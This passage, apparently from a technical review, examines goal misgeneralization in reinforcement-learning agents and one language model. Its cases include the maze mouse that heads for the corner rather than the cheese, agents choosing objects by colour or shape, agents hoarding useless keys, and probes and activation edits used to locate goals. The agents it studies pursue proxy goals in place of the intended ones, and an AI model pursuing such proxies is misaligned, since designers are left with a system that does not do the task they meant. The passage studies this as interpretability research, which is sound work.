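A second measurement came out weaker. In 30 mazes the team averaged the change in the action probabilities over every open square, and compared the eleven channels with eleven others picked at random:

| Swapped channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

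For the random channels, the cheese's position makes no difference, as expected. But the cheese-tracking channels have a larger effect than the random ones even when the cheese does not move, which the hypothesis does not predict. In the forum post, Turner calls these numbers somewhat weaker than expected. The team suspects that it picked channels with a large influence on behaviour in general. With the cheese in the same place, swapping channel 55 alone had three times the effect of swapping one arbitrarily chosen channel (0.18% against 0.06%), which is some evidence for this. The average also includes every corridor square where only one direction makes sense, which dilutes any effect at the forks.

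Swaps have known weaknesses, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, lists several: a swap may carry correlated variables along with the intended one, it may create internal states that never occur naturally, and other circuits may do the same job. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is devoted to the unnatural states. A software library, *reward-lens* (2026), turns the worry into a check, which measures how far a swapped activation a lies from those in normal runs:

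D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of that component's activations in normal runs, and the library flags anything with D above 2.

Such a check would probably pass the maze swaps, because each channel's activations come from a real maze and are normal on their own, but the combination is abnormal. After a different-placement swap, the eleven channels mark one cheese position while the rest of the network may still encode the true one. A same-placement swap creates no such conflict, so it is not a perfect control, and part of the 29-point gap could come from the conflict itself.

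A count of changed actions can't rule this out, because it includes changes in any direction. A better measure would be how often the mouse turns towards the swapped-in position. Mini and colleagues give examples instead of this frequency. The mouse went to the position of the other maze's cheese when it was near the training region, but mostly ignored it and went to the upper right when it was far away.

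### Steering the mouse

If the channels work by marking a position, writing in a position by hand should also move the mouse. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, out of 32,768 activations in the layer, and the mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured the effect with the cheese removed, using the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the route to the target:

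P = (π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the squares on the route, aᵢ is the action that leads to the next square, and t is the number of steps. Averaged over all target squares in 13 × 13 mazes, P was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

P is best used to compare interventions, not as a success rate. On a ten-step route, a geometric mean of 0.647 gives the mouse about a 1.3% chance of walking the whole route without a wrong or idle step, and 0.695 gives about 2.6%. The true rate of arrival is higher, because the mouse can still arrive after a mistake.

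Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, and the team concluded that the network also tracks cheese in ways they had not found. The edits worked less well in larger mazes and for targets far from the route to the top right corner, and in some mazes they did not change the most likely path at all. Turner roughly guessed that in the largest mazes they succeed 50% of the time for targets in the top left and 14% for targets in the bottom right. The mouse also tends to ignore real cheese when it is far from the top right corner.

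Another edit removed the cheese instead of moving it. The team ran the network on a maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at its starting square, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. They called this difference the cheese vector and subtracted it from the activations at every later step:

h′ = h − (h_cheese − h_no cheese)

In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square, while adding it had no effect. The vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place, so it seems to depend on the cheese's position and not on the walls. The team's explanation is that subtracting the vector mostly stops the network from detecting cheese at that spot, whereas detecting the cheese more strongly doesn't change the mouse's behavior. In a few mazes, though,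 the edited mouse behaved differently from a mouse in a maze without cheese.

A reader of the forum post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation, when it might just hold the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that "motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a location. The experiments fit the reader's description at least as well, because every edit changed where the cheese seemed to be or whether it seemed present.

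### A channel for "up"

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a forum study from July 2023, started at the other end of the same network. It used two mazes that differ by one wall, so that the mouse has to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. It then looked for channels whose activations differed strongly between the two mazes.

Channel 121 stood out in the last convolutional layer, just before the dense layers. Its only spatial pattern was high values around the mouse, so the author summed its activations over the whole grid. The pair of mazes and their rotated copies made eight mazes in total. The sum was 36.7 and 35.3 in the two mazes where the cheese was up, and between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six. At this point channel 121 looked like a detector for "the cheese is up".

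The next test placed the mouse on the decision square in random 25 × 25 mazes and kept only mazes in which the sum exceeded 30. It used 1,000 training-like mazes, with the cheese inside the 5 × 5 region, and 1,000 with the cheese outside it. The author repeated the test for channel 73, which seemed to stand for "right". In the table, "that way" means up for channel 121 and right for channel 73. On a decision square, the cheese and the corner are always in different directions.

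| | Cheese in region, cheese lies that way | Cheese in region, corner lies that way | Cheese elsewhere, cheese lies that way | Cheese elsewhere, corner lies that way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Channel 121:** mouse goes up | 99.5% | 0.2% | 34.7% | 60.4% |
| **Channel 121:** mouse doesn't go up | 0% | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| **Channel 73:** mouse goes right | 98% | 0% | 33% | 65% |
| **Channel 73:** mouse doesn't go right | 0% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

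Adding up the cells gives the accuracy of three different readings of a high sum:

| What a high sum might mean | Channel 121, cheese in region | Channel 121, cheese elsewhere | Channel 73, cheese in region | Channel 73, cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cheese lies that way | 99.5% | 39.1% | 98% | 33% |
| The corner lies that way | 0.5% | 60.9% | 2% | 67% |
| The mouse will go that way | 99.7% | 95.1% | 98% | 98% |

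Reading channel 121 as "the cheese is up" is almost perfectly accurate in training-like mazes but worse than chance in other mazes. Reading it as "the corner is up" is more accurate in those other mazes but fails completely in the training-like ones. Only the mouse's next move fits the channel's activity in both kinds of maze.

All of these mazes started with a high sum, so the tables show what the mouse does when the channel is active, but not how often the channel is active when the mouse goes up. Other channels may cause many of the upward moves.

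The author warns that the contrast between the two sets of mazes is probably exaggerated. When the cheese is in the region, the decision square is on average closer to both the cheese and the corner, and the author did not control for this. Since Mini and colleagues found that distance helps predict whether the mouse goes for the cheese, some of the drop from 99.5% to 39.1% may reflect distance rather than the unfamiliar position. Comparing mazes with equally long routes from the decision square to the cheese would remove only part of the problem, because cheese outside the region is also farther from the corner by construction.

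### Switching the channel off

The tables alone don't show whether channel 121 pushes the mouse up or merely reflects a decision made elsewhere in the network. To test this, the author set the channel to zero throughout 1,000 mazes with the cheese exactly in the bottom right corner. The mouse starts in the bottom left, so it rarely needs to go up, and an upward push should mostly hurt its performance.

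| | Original mouse found the cheese | Original mouse didn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Edited mouse found the cheese** | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| **Edited mouse didn't** | 3.5% | 42.2% |

The edit raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. Both versions ran in the same mazes, so the edit's effect shows in the mazes where their outcomes differed. It helped in 15.7% of mazes and hurt in 3.5%, far too large a difference to be due to chance in a sample of 1,000. The post's figures for the four possible outcomes add up to only 98%, with no explanation for the gap.

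So channel 121 influences the route, and its influence is harmful in these mazes. Anything that weakened upward movement would help when the cheese is at the bottom, so the improvement is not evidence that the edit made the mouse seek cheese more strongly. The same edit should hurt when the cheese is at the top. The author did not report zeroing an unrelated channel for comparison, so the experiment lacks a control like the same-placement swap.

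These mazes were 15 × 15, while the tables above come from 25 × 25 mazes. The author used smaller mazes because the mouse almost never finds cheese in the bottom right of the largest ones, and says that the channels mean the same thing at other sizes. Zeroing also suits some channels better than others. Channel 121 is often close to zero anyway, but channel 7 in the same layer ranges from about 20 to 55, so setting it to zero would put the network in a state it never normally reaches.

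Even without channel 121, the mouse missed the cheese in over 40% of the mazes, so other channels must also steer it away. The author lists ten channels with apparent directions, such as 112 for left and 123 for down, but checked only 121 and 73 on random mazes. The author hypothesizes that each of these channels pushes for one move, sometimes towards the cheese and sometimes towards the corner, and that the final layers add up the pushes. The author guesses that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then began to learn about the cheese, and that training stopped before it lost the old habit. Saved copies of the network from different points in training could be used to test this guess.

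### Cheese, corner and action

A readout of the cheese's direction can therefore also go wrong by tracking the action the agent is about to take, a problem that did not come up in the coin and wall example. In most of the training data, that action coincides with the direction of both the cheese and the corner. Checking the readout only against the intended goal (the cheese) and the proxy (the corner) does not test whether it tracks the action instead.

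We can extend the constructed probe from the coin example to show how this affects a fitted probe. Let c be +1 if the cheese lies up and −1 if it doesn't, and define k the same way for the corner and m for the mouse's next move. Suppose a late layer holds c, k and 3m, where the action plausibly has the largest amplitude because the layer is close to the output. The probe has to predict c.

On the long stretch where both routes run together, a competent mouse follows them, so c = k = m. The fit with the smallest weights gives each feature a share proportional to its squared amplitude:

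(c + k + 9m) / 11

Now add training-like decision squares, where the mouse turns to the cheese and away from the corner. Any weight on k now causes errors, so the corner drops out:

(c + 9m) / 10

The probe is still mostly a readout of the action. Here is what both versions output in four situations:

| Situation | c | k | m | Probe fitted on the shared stretch | Probe fitted on decision squares too |
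|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared stretch, mouse follows it up | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Decision square, mouse goes up to the cheese | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Decision square, mouse goes up to the corner | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Shared stretch leads up, mouse turns away | +1 | +1 | −1 | −0.64 | −0.80 |

In the last two rows, both probes get the sign of c wrong and the sign of m right.

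Training-like mazes rarely supply those rows. In its training mazes the agent takes the cheese almost every time, so the direction of the cheese matches the agent's action even at the decision square. Moving the cheese within the 5 × 5 region separates it from the corner but not from the action. A readout of the agent's target is therefore harder to tell from a readout of its next move when the agent is more reliable.

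A test set needs all of the last three rows to separate the three readouts. Across those rows, in order, a cheese readout should be positive, negative, positive; a corner readout negative, positive, positive; and an action readout positive, positive, negative. Mazes with cheese outside the region supply the two kinds of decision square, because this mouse sometimes goes for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. The mouse less often leaves a route that leads to both, but Mini and colleagues did find mazes where it reached neither. A single junction can separate all three readouts only if one exit leads to the cheese, another leads to the corner, and the mouse takes a third that leads to neither.

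The measurements on channel 121 come close to this design. In 648 of the 1,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere and a high sum, either the mouse's move or the cheese's direction was up, but not both, and the channel matched the move in 604 of those. The same was true of the move and the corner's direction in 352 mazes, and the channel matched the move in 347 of those.

In the Sokoban network they analysed, Taufeeque and colleagues used the label "agent right" for channels that are active on squares from which the agent would move right. This label describes the move without implying a purpose. If channel 121 had been studied only in training-like mazes, the label "direction to the cheese" would have looked equally justified.

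### From the cheese's position to the mouse's move

The eleven middle channels keep tracking the cheese wherever it is, while channel 121 stops pointing to it once the cheese leaves the training region. These findings are compatible because the channels are at different stages of the computation. The middle layer represents the positions of objects, and by the last convolutional layer the network has largely turned them into moves, which is consistent with what *High-level interpretability* reports. The mouse can therefore walk past the cheese even when an earlier layer marks the cheese's position correctly.

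*Exploring shard-like behavior*, a 2024 paper, studied the same network in 15 × 15 mazes without inner walls. Probes could detect whether a maze contained cheese from nearly every layer, and were still about 90% accurate at the policy output. At the middle layer that Mini and colleagues had examined, a single activation was enough to detect the cheese, and a probe on 10,000 activations predicted the distance between mouse and cheese with an R² of 0.98.

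The study then measured how much each layer's activations changed when cheese was added to the maze. In early layers, the change was about the same wherever the mouse stood. In later layers, it was large when the mouse was next to the cheese and faded once the mouse was about four diagonal squares away. The cheese's presence thus remains readable almost everywhere, but its fading effect on the late layers would explain why the mouse often ignores distant cheese that the middle layer still marks.

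In this measurement, the cheese stayed in the bottom left corner while the mouse moved diagonally towards the top right. The mouse therefore got farther from the cheese exactly as it got closer to the training region, and either change could have weakened the effect. Pictures of the mouse's preferred moves with the cheese in other places also showed a mostly local influence, which favours distance from the cheese as the explanation. But the study changed no activations to test what caused the behaviour, and mazes without walls are very different from anything in the network's training.

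Swaps at successive layers could show where the network shifts from representing the cheese's position to representing the mouse's move. In the middle layer, a swap from a maze with the same cheese position but different walls rarely alters the action. In a layer that represents moves, the same swap should alter the action often, because the other maze's walls may require a different move from the same square. A swap into that layer from a maze where the cheese is elsewhere but the mouse makes the same move should rarely alter the action. A probe trained on data in which the cheese's position and the move coincide is likely to start reading the move instead of the cheese at the layer where the first swap begins to alter the action often and the second stops doing so.

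## Mazes with two objects: colour, shape and target identity

In the cheese mazes, the intended goal was an object and the proxy was a place, so moving the object was enough to separate them. An object's colour and shape move with it, so to separate those, a researcher has to offer the agent objects it never saw in training.

Langosco and colleagues did this in the conflict test mentioned earlier, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The objects were placed at random, so a consistent choice had to come from how they looked. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

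Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on what the designer wanted. Training rewarded the agent for touching an object that was both yellow and a line, which gave it no reason to prefer one feature to the other.

### What the agent could see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with the original test. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 × 64 for the agent, which leaves two or three pixels per square in the largest mazes. Shrinking the image made lines vanish in about half of the levels they sampled, while gems vanished in only 20%.

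If an agent had no preference, went for whichever object it could see, and picked at random when it saw both or neither, it would still take the gem 65% of the time, since 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.65. The observed 89% is well above that, but comparing it with 50% would exaggerate the preference.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes, and tested each one on 1,000 mazes. An agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they counted a choice rate of 80% as a full preference.

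Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. When the researchers made the line green, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Both groups remained competent.

The explanation they propose lies in how a computer stores colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is full red plus full green. On a black background, the objects look like this in each grid:

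| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line | nothing |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both. An agent that uses only the green grid can't see a red line, so it takes the gem and appears to choose by colour. If the line is green, the agent sees both objects, and the line looks exactly as it did in training, so the agent may take it and appear to choose by shape. The agent's proxy is brightness in one grid, which nobody had listed as a candidate.

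To test this, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. As the explanation predicts, agents that more strongly preferred the green line to the red one also tended to more strongly prefer the yellow gem to the red line (R² = 0.56).

One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned the shape too. The researchers also trained 100 agents on a red line, which appears in only one grid, and expected no misgeneralization. But when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and about half the gem. This result has no explanation so far.

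Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A finding about what one network tracks may therefore not hold for a network trained in the same way from another seed.

### Twelve goals and 276 test pairs

Testing an agent on a single pair of objects gave misleading results, because the same agent could appear to follow colour in one test and shape in another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, varied the objects systematically. They trained each agent in random 8 × 8 mazes to reach one of 12 possible goal objects, which were black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring.

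The researchers trained one agent on each of 12 goals. They then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight red or black goals, which gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all. They trained another 190 agents with a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward, for a total of 298.

The test added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. The resulting four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

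To summarize these choices, they used Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. Each object gets a score V for a given agent, and the predicted probability that the agent picks A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

An advantage of 200 points means a 76% chance. The researchers treated "reaching neither" as a third object with a score of zero. If an object has a negative score, the agent usually fails to reach it when the only alternative is reaching nothing. They scored each feature by averaging the scores of all objects that have it, so the score for "cross" is the average for the black, red, blue and green crosses.

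Such scores can describe an agent only if its choices are roughly consistent. No set of scores would fit an agent that picked A over B, B over C and C over A. To test for consistency, Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. Nothing in training required this consistency, since the agents trained without distractors had never had to choose between two objects.

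Shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Goals from the first training stage also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded either. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

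### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its sequence of training goals, without looking at the network. It gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the two. With objects A and B in the maze,

P(agent reaches A) = e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. The model simulates training by gradually raising the value of the rewarded object. If the simulation runs to the end without a distractor, it stops at a fixed level, about 1.43 in the fitted model, having made the smallest change to its underlying variables that reaches this level.

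The constructed coin probe followed the same rule, giving most of the credit to the feature with the larger amplitude. Here the fitted strengths correspond to the squared amplitudes: 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the plus and the ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Red is weaker than the cross but stronger than the diamond, which matches the exception among the agents. The model also has terms for confusion between features, so training on one can raise or lower the value of another.

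The values below follow from the fitted strengths and confusion terms, assuming that every feature starts at zero and each stage runs to the end. Both assumptions simplify the full model.

| Training goals | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
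| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

Training on the red diamond already gives the red cross a value of 0.60, because the cross is also red. The second stage only has to add 0.83, and part of that goes to red again, so the cross ends up at 0.36 instead of 0.97. The diamond keeps nearly all of its value because nothing in the second stage penalizes it. Reversing the order of the stages leaves the cross at 0.82.

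The full model has 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents. It predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of the clear cases, compared with 77.28% for a version that used only the last training goal. It also did better than that version when Brown and Young fitted both to single-stage agents and tested them on two-stage agents. But a version without the order of the stages did almost as well (87.10%), so most of the benefit comes from including all of an agent's training goals.

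A model that adds a value for colour to a value for shape is also too simple. Even when Brown and Young fitted these values directly to each agent's choices, the model fit clearly worse than one with a separate value for each object. Some agents seem to value particular combinations of colour and shape beyond what the two features contribute separately.

### Why colour won in one study and shape in the other

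Brown and Young attribute the strength of shape to convolutional networks, which earlier studies found classify objects more by shape than by colour. That can't be the whole explanation, because Langosco and colleagues' agents were also convolutional networks.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, also got the opposite result. They trained image classifiers on simple figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. Three quite different architectures relied mainly on colour. Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks tend to rely on the feature with the shortest description, and colour is simpler to describe than shape.

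How hard it is to recognize a shape depends on how the experimenter draws it. In the large mazes of Langosco and colleagues, an object covers a few pixels at most, so little of its shape is visible. In Brown and Young's mazes, each object fills a 16 × 16 pixel square, and every red cross is an identical picture. A network can recognize the cross by matching a fixed pattern, without learning a general concept of a cross. The figures used by Scimeca and colleagues varied in position and often in size or orientation, which makes matching a fixed pattern harder.

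The colours also differ. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent that reads either one can see a yellow gem. Brown and Young use red, green and blue, which each have their own grid, so none has that advantage. A preference for shape could still come partly from the encoding. On a white floor, for example, a red cross and a blue cross appear as the same dark cross in the green grid.

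Neither study therefore establishes a general preference for colour or shape. An experiment could show which of these differences matters by putting a yellow line and a yellow gem into Brown and Young's mazes at several resolutions, with many seeds for each. Brown and Young trained each agent with one seed. However, they averaged over many goals, so a few odd seeds are unlikely to have produced the overall pattern.

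### One path, four possible targets

These experiments measured only what the agents chose. Comparing a network's activations while the agent pursues different targets doesn't isolate how the network represents each target, because the routes differ too. A study of Heist, another Procgen game, kept the route fixed. In Heist, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opens a lock with each, and then reaches a gem.

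The researchers recorded one walk through a T-shaped maze. At every step they made four versions of the picture, with a blue key, green key, red key or gem at the target, and ran the network on each. The walls and the agent's position were the same in all four.

The same channels in the network responded to all four objects, but their average activation was higher for some objects than for others. Over the walk, these averages rose and fell together, with a mean correlation between objects of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

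The high correlations are not surprising, since everything except one object was identical. The differences in level might also come from the pixels alone, and an untrained-network baseline could test this.

The researchers also tested what the levels do by changing the activations. They put all four objects in a maze without locks, where the agent could go straight to any of them. Without any change, it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer, it went to the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time.

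So the level affects the choice, but it may not represent the object's identity. In normal play, the green key becomes the target only after the blue one is gone, so the target's identity coincides with the stage of the game. One channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode as the agent collected the objects. Adding a constant could therefore make the network behave as if the blue key were already gone. The researchers favour an explanation of this kind, in which negative activations mark places the agent still has to visit.

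A second intervention supports this conclusion. The researchers set activations to zero everywhere except in the region around a chosen object, and the agent always went to that region. When they shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed regions, whatever was in them. These activations seem to control where the agent goes more than which kind of object it pursues.

The researchers also trained linear probes to identify the current target. Accuracy was 99.3% in the third convolutional layer but only 20.0% in the first, although some single channels in the first layer detected particular objects with over 90% accuracy. A probe on the whole layer could have used those channels, so its low score probably reflects poor fitting rather than missing information. The high score in the third layer may not show that the probe reads the agent's goal, because the keys still visible on the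 screen indicate which one comes next, and a probe could identify the target from those alone. To separate the goal from this visual cue, the data would have to include episodes in which the agent goes for a key out of order.

### What crossing many features adds

In a fully crossed design, the test set contains every combination of the features. Scimeca and colleagues used one to measure which feature a classifier follows. If each of K features has L possible values, there are L^K combinations, and the score for feature k is

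acc_k = average over all combinations of P(the classifier's answer matches feature k)

A classifier that follows only colour scores 1 for colour and 1/L for every other feature, because those features match only by chance. Intermediate scores show that the classifier follows a mixture of features, which a single conflict level can hide by forcing a choice between them.

The scores can also show that the list of features is incomplete. Scimeca and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. The classifiers labelled such faces with 100% accuracy, but their scores on the crossed photographs were too low for the three features to explain that accuracy. The classifiers had apparently used another feature that nobody had labelled. In the mazes, changing the line from red to green similarly exposed the colour grids.

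Some agents pursue different goals in different situations. Dorn, Alex and Krueger, in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of goals, and they suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which one. Brown and Young's scores average over 100 mazes per pair, so an agent that always went to the nearer object would look indifferent. The experimental design should therefore account for the layout, which also mattered for the mouse that went for the cheese when it was nearby and for the corner otherwise.

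These tests supply probe labels that the training reward can't. Suppose a probe is meant to read the target of an agent trained to reach a red cross, and the maze contains a blue cross and a red ring. Neither object is a red cross, so the agent's choice defines the correct answer, not the reward. If the agent was trained in two stages, labels based on the latest training goal could be wrong whenever the agent follows an older preference instead.

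The agents' consistency makes the raw-observation baseline hard to beat. A list of 24 scores predicts nearly nine in ten of an agent's clear preferences, so a probe that recognizes both objects in the picture and has learned the agent's ranking could score well without reading the agent's current target. Episodes in which the agent goes against its usual preference are the most informative. If a probe on activations from before the first move predicts these exceptions better than a baseline given the ranking and the distances to both objects, the probe is reading something about the agent's choice in that maze.

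## Useless keys in a maze game and a language model's grid world

A gem or a corner can become a proxy because it looks like the intended goal or lies in the same place. A proxy can also be something the agent needs to reach the goal. Langosco and colleagues tested this with Keys and Chests, a maze game they adapted from Heist, following a suggestion by Matthew Barnett. The agent picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. Only opening chests earns a reward.

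The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them could never open anything. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game draws in the top right corner of the picture. Its average reward was much lower than in training.

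Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because keys appear more often than rewards. The critic could also contribute, since picking up a key should raise the critic's estimate, much as a step towards the wall did in CoinRun.

### In training, every key is useful

Suppose a training maze starts with n keys and 2n chests, all within reach. Opening a chest uses up one key, so after j openings there are n − j keys left, including any the agent holds, and 2n − j chests. There are always n more chests than keys, so every remaining key can open a chest. The labels "here is a key" and "here is a useful key" are therefore identical throughout training. They differ only when the agent holds as many keys as there are chests left, which can happen in the test mazes.

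The two goals coincide less closely. An agent that collected keys and ignored chests would earn almost nothing, so Langosco and colleagues describe the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who built their own version of the game, suggest a proxy reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, with η between 0 and 1. The game does not determine η, and whether a level distinguishes the two goals can depend on its value.

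As an invented example, an agent stands in a straight corridor with one key in hand. There is a chest 2 steps to the left, a second key 10 steps to the right, and a second chest 3 steps beyond that key. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in both studies, the two sensible routes give these returns:

| Route | Steps at which chests open | Return from chests |
|---|---|---|
| Left chest first | 2 and 17 | 1.983 |
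| Key first, then right chest, then left chest | 13 and 28 | 1.961 |

The first route is about 1% better for the intended goal. The second route is better for the proxy if η is below about 0.15, because getting the key early is then more valuable. At higher values of η, the first route is better for both. In other mazes, taking two keys before the first chest is the best plan for the intended goal too, so an early detour to a key isn't always a mistake.

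Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore call their levels only approximately distinguishing or non-distinguishing. Levels with 3 keys and 10 chests count as non-distinguishing, and levels with 10 keys and 3 chests count as distinguishing. Even a distinguishing level may not penalize collecting keys if all the keys lie along the shortest path through the chests.

They had no exact proxy reward to measure, so they recorded the average number of keys the agent carried in levels with three chests. An average above three suggests that the agent is collecting too many. By this measure, the agents with low rewards were still competent at collecting keys. Under standard training, misgeneralization persisted until about 10% of the training levels had surplus keys, the same share as in their corner maze.

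As in the cheese mazes, discounting penalizes detours only weakly. Episodes last at most 128 steps, and 0.999¹²⁷ is about 0.88, so even the longest possible delay reduces a chest's reward by only about 12%. An agent loses more than that only if it runs out of time with chests unopened.

Neither study trained a probe on these agents. A probe for "this key is useful" could not learn anything from the original training mazes, because every key in them is useful. Training it would require mazes in which the number of keys held and the number of chests left vary independently.

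### Three key layouts for a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a different kind of agent grids that contained useless keys. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, is an open-weight language model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At each step it receives the grid as text, with one symbol per square for walls, open floor, the agent and the goal, and it replies with a move. The prompt sets the intended goal by asking for the shortest route to the goal square. The researchers did not train the model on these grids, so any habit of collecting keys must come from its earlier training or from the prompt.

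They used three layouts with a key:

- A locked door blocks the way to the goal, so the agent needs the key.
- The door is gone, so the key has no use.
- Two equally short paths lead to the goal, and a useless key lies on one of them.

They recorded 100 runs in each of the first two layouts, and 100 pairs of runs in the third, with and without the key.

| | Key and door | Key, no door | Two paths, with key | Two paths, without key |
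|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Moves that were optimal | 98.7% | 97.2% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Picked up the key | 100% | 17% | 67.3% | – |

In the layout without a door, 75% of the suboptimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model handles necessary keys well but is also drawn to useless ones. The effect is weaker than in Keys and Chests, since the model ignored the useless key in most runs and nearly always reached the goal.

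The 75% needs a baseline. Only about 3% of moves in this layout were suboptimal, and some of those would have gone towards the key's square even if it had been empty. Running the model on the same grid without the key would show how many.

Taking the key path in the third layout isn't a mistake, because both paths are equally short. The 67.3% is therefore evidence of a preference, but only if the model would otherwise choose each path about half the time. The drop in success from 75.5% to 71.4% could easily be chance, and the share of optimal moves was slightly higher with the key.

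The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with goals, since collecting keys is common in games. The prompt is another possible cause, because its instructions for these layouts explain how keys and doors work and say to fetch the key first if a door blocks the way. Removing that explanation, or replacing the key with an object that has no association with goals, would help to separate the two causes.

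### Reading the grid from the activations

To find out what the model represents, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on grids without keys or doors. They recorded activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, which come after the grid. A token is a unit of text that the model processes, and each square of the grid is one token. Each probe receives these activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicts whether the square is wall, open floor, the agent, the goal or outside the grid. Applying the probe to every square produces a decoded map.

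The researchers compared a linear probe with a two-layer probe. The last three rows of the table are for the two-layer probe, and the final row shows how often the square it rated most likely to be the goal was actually the goal.

| Grid size | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two-layer probe | 72.4% | 69.4% | 74.7% | 70.7% | 69.0% |
| Accuracy, linear probe | 20.3% | 28.7% | 31.6% | 27.6% | 39.1% |
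| Goal recall | 99% | 93% | 83% | 94% | 87% |
| Goal precision | 30% | 18% | 15% | 9% | 7% |
| Likeliest goal square correct | 80% | 52% | 37% | 40% | 20% |

The two-layer probe is thus about 70% accurate, while the linear probe reaches 39% at best. High recall with low precision means the probe marks a patch of squares around the goal. On the largest grids, a recall of 87% and a precision of 7% imply that it labels about 12 squares per grid as the goal. The probe still finds the goal 20% of the time, while a random guess among the 169 inner squares would find it less than 1% of the time.

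Arghal and colleagues infer from the gap between the two probes that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. But the linear probe's design could explain much of the gap. Its score for label k at the square (x, y) is

w_k·h + u_k x + v_k y + b_k

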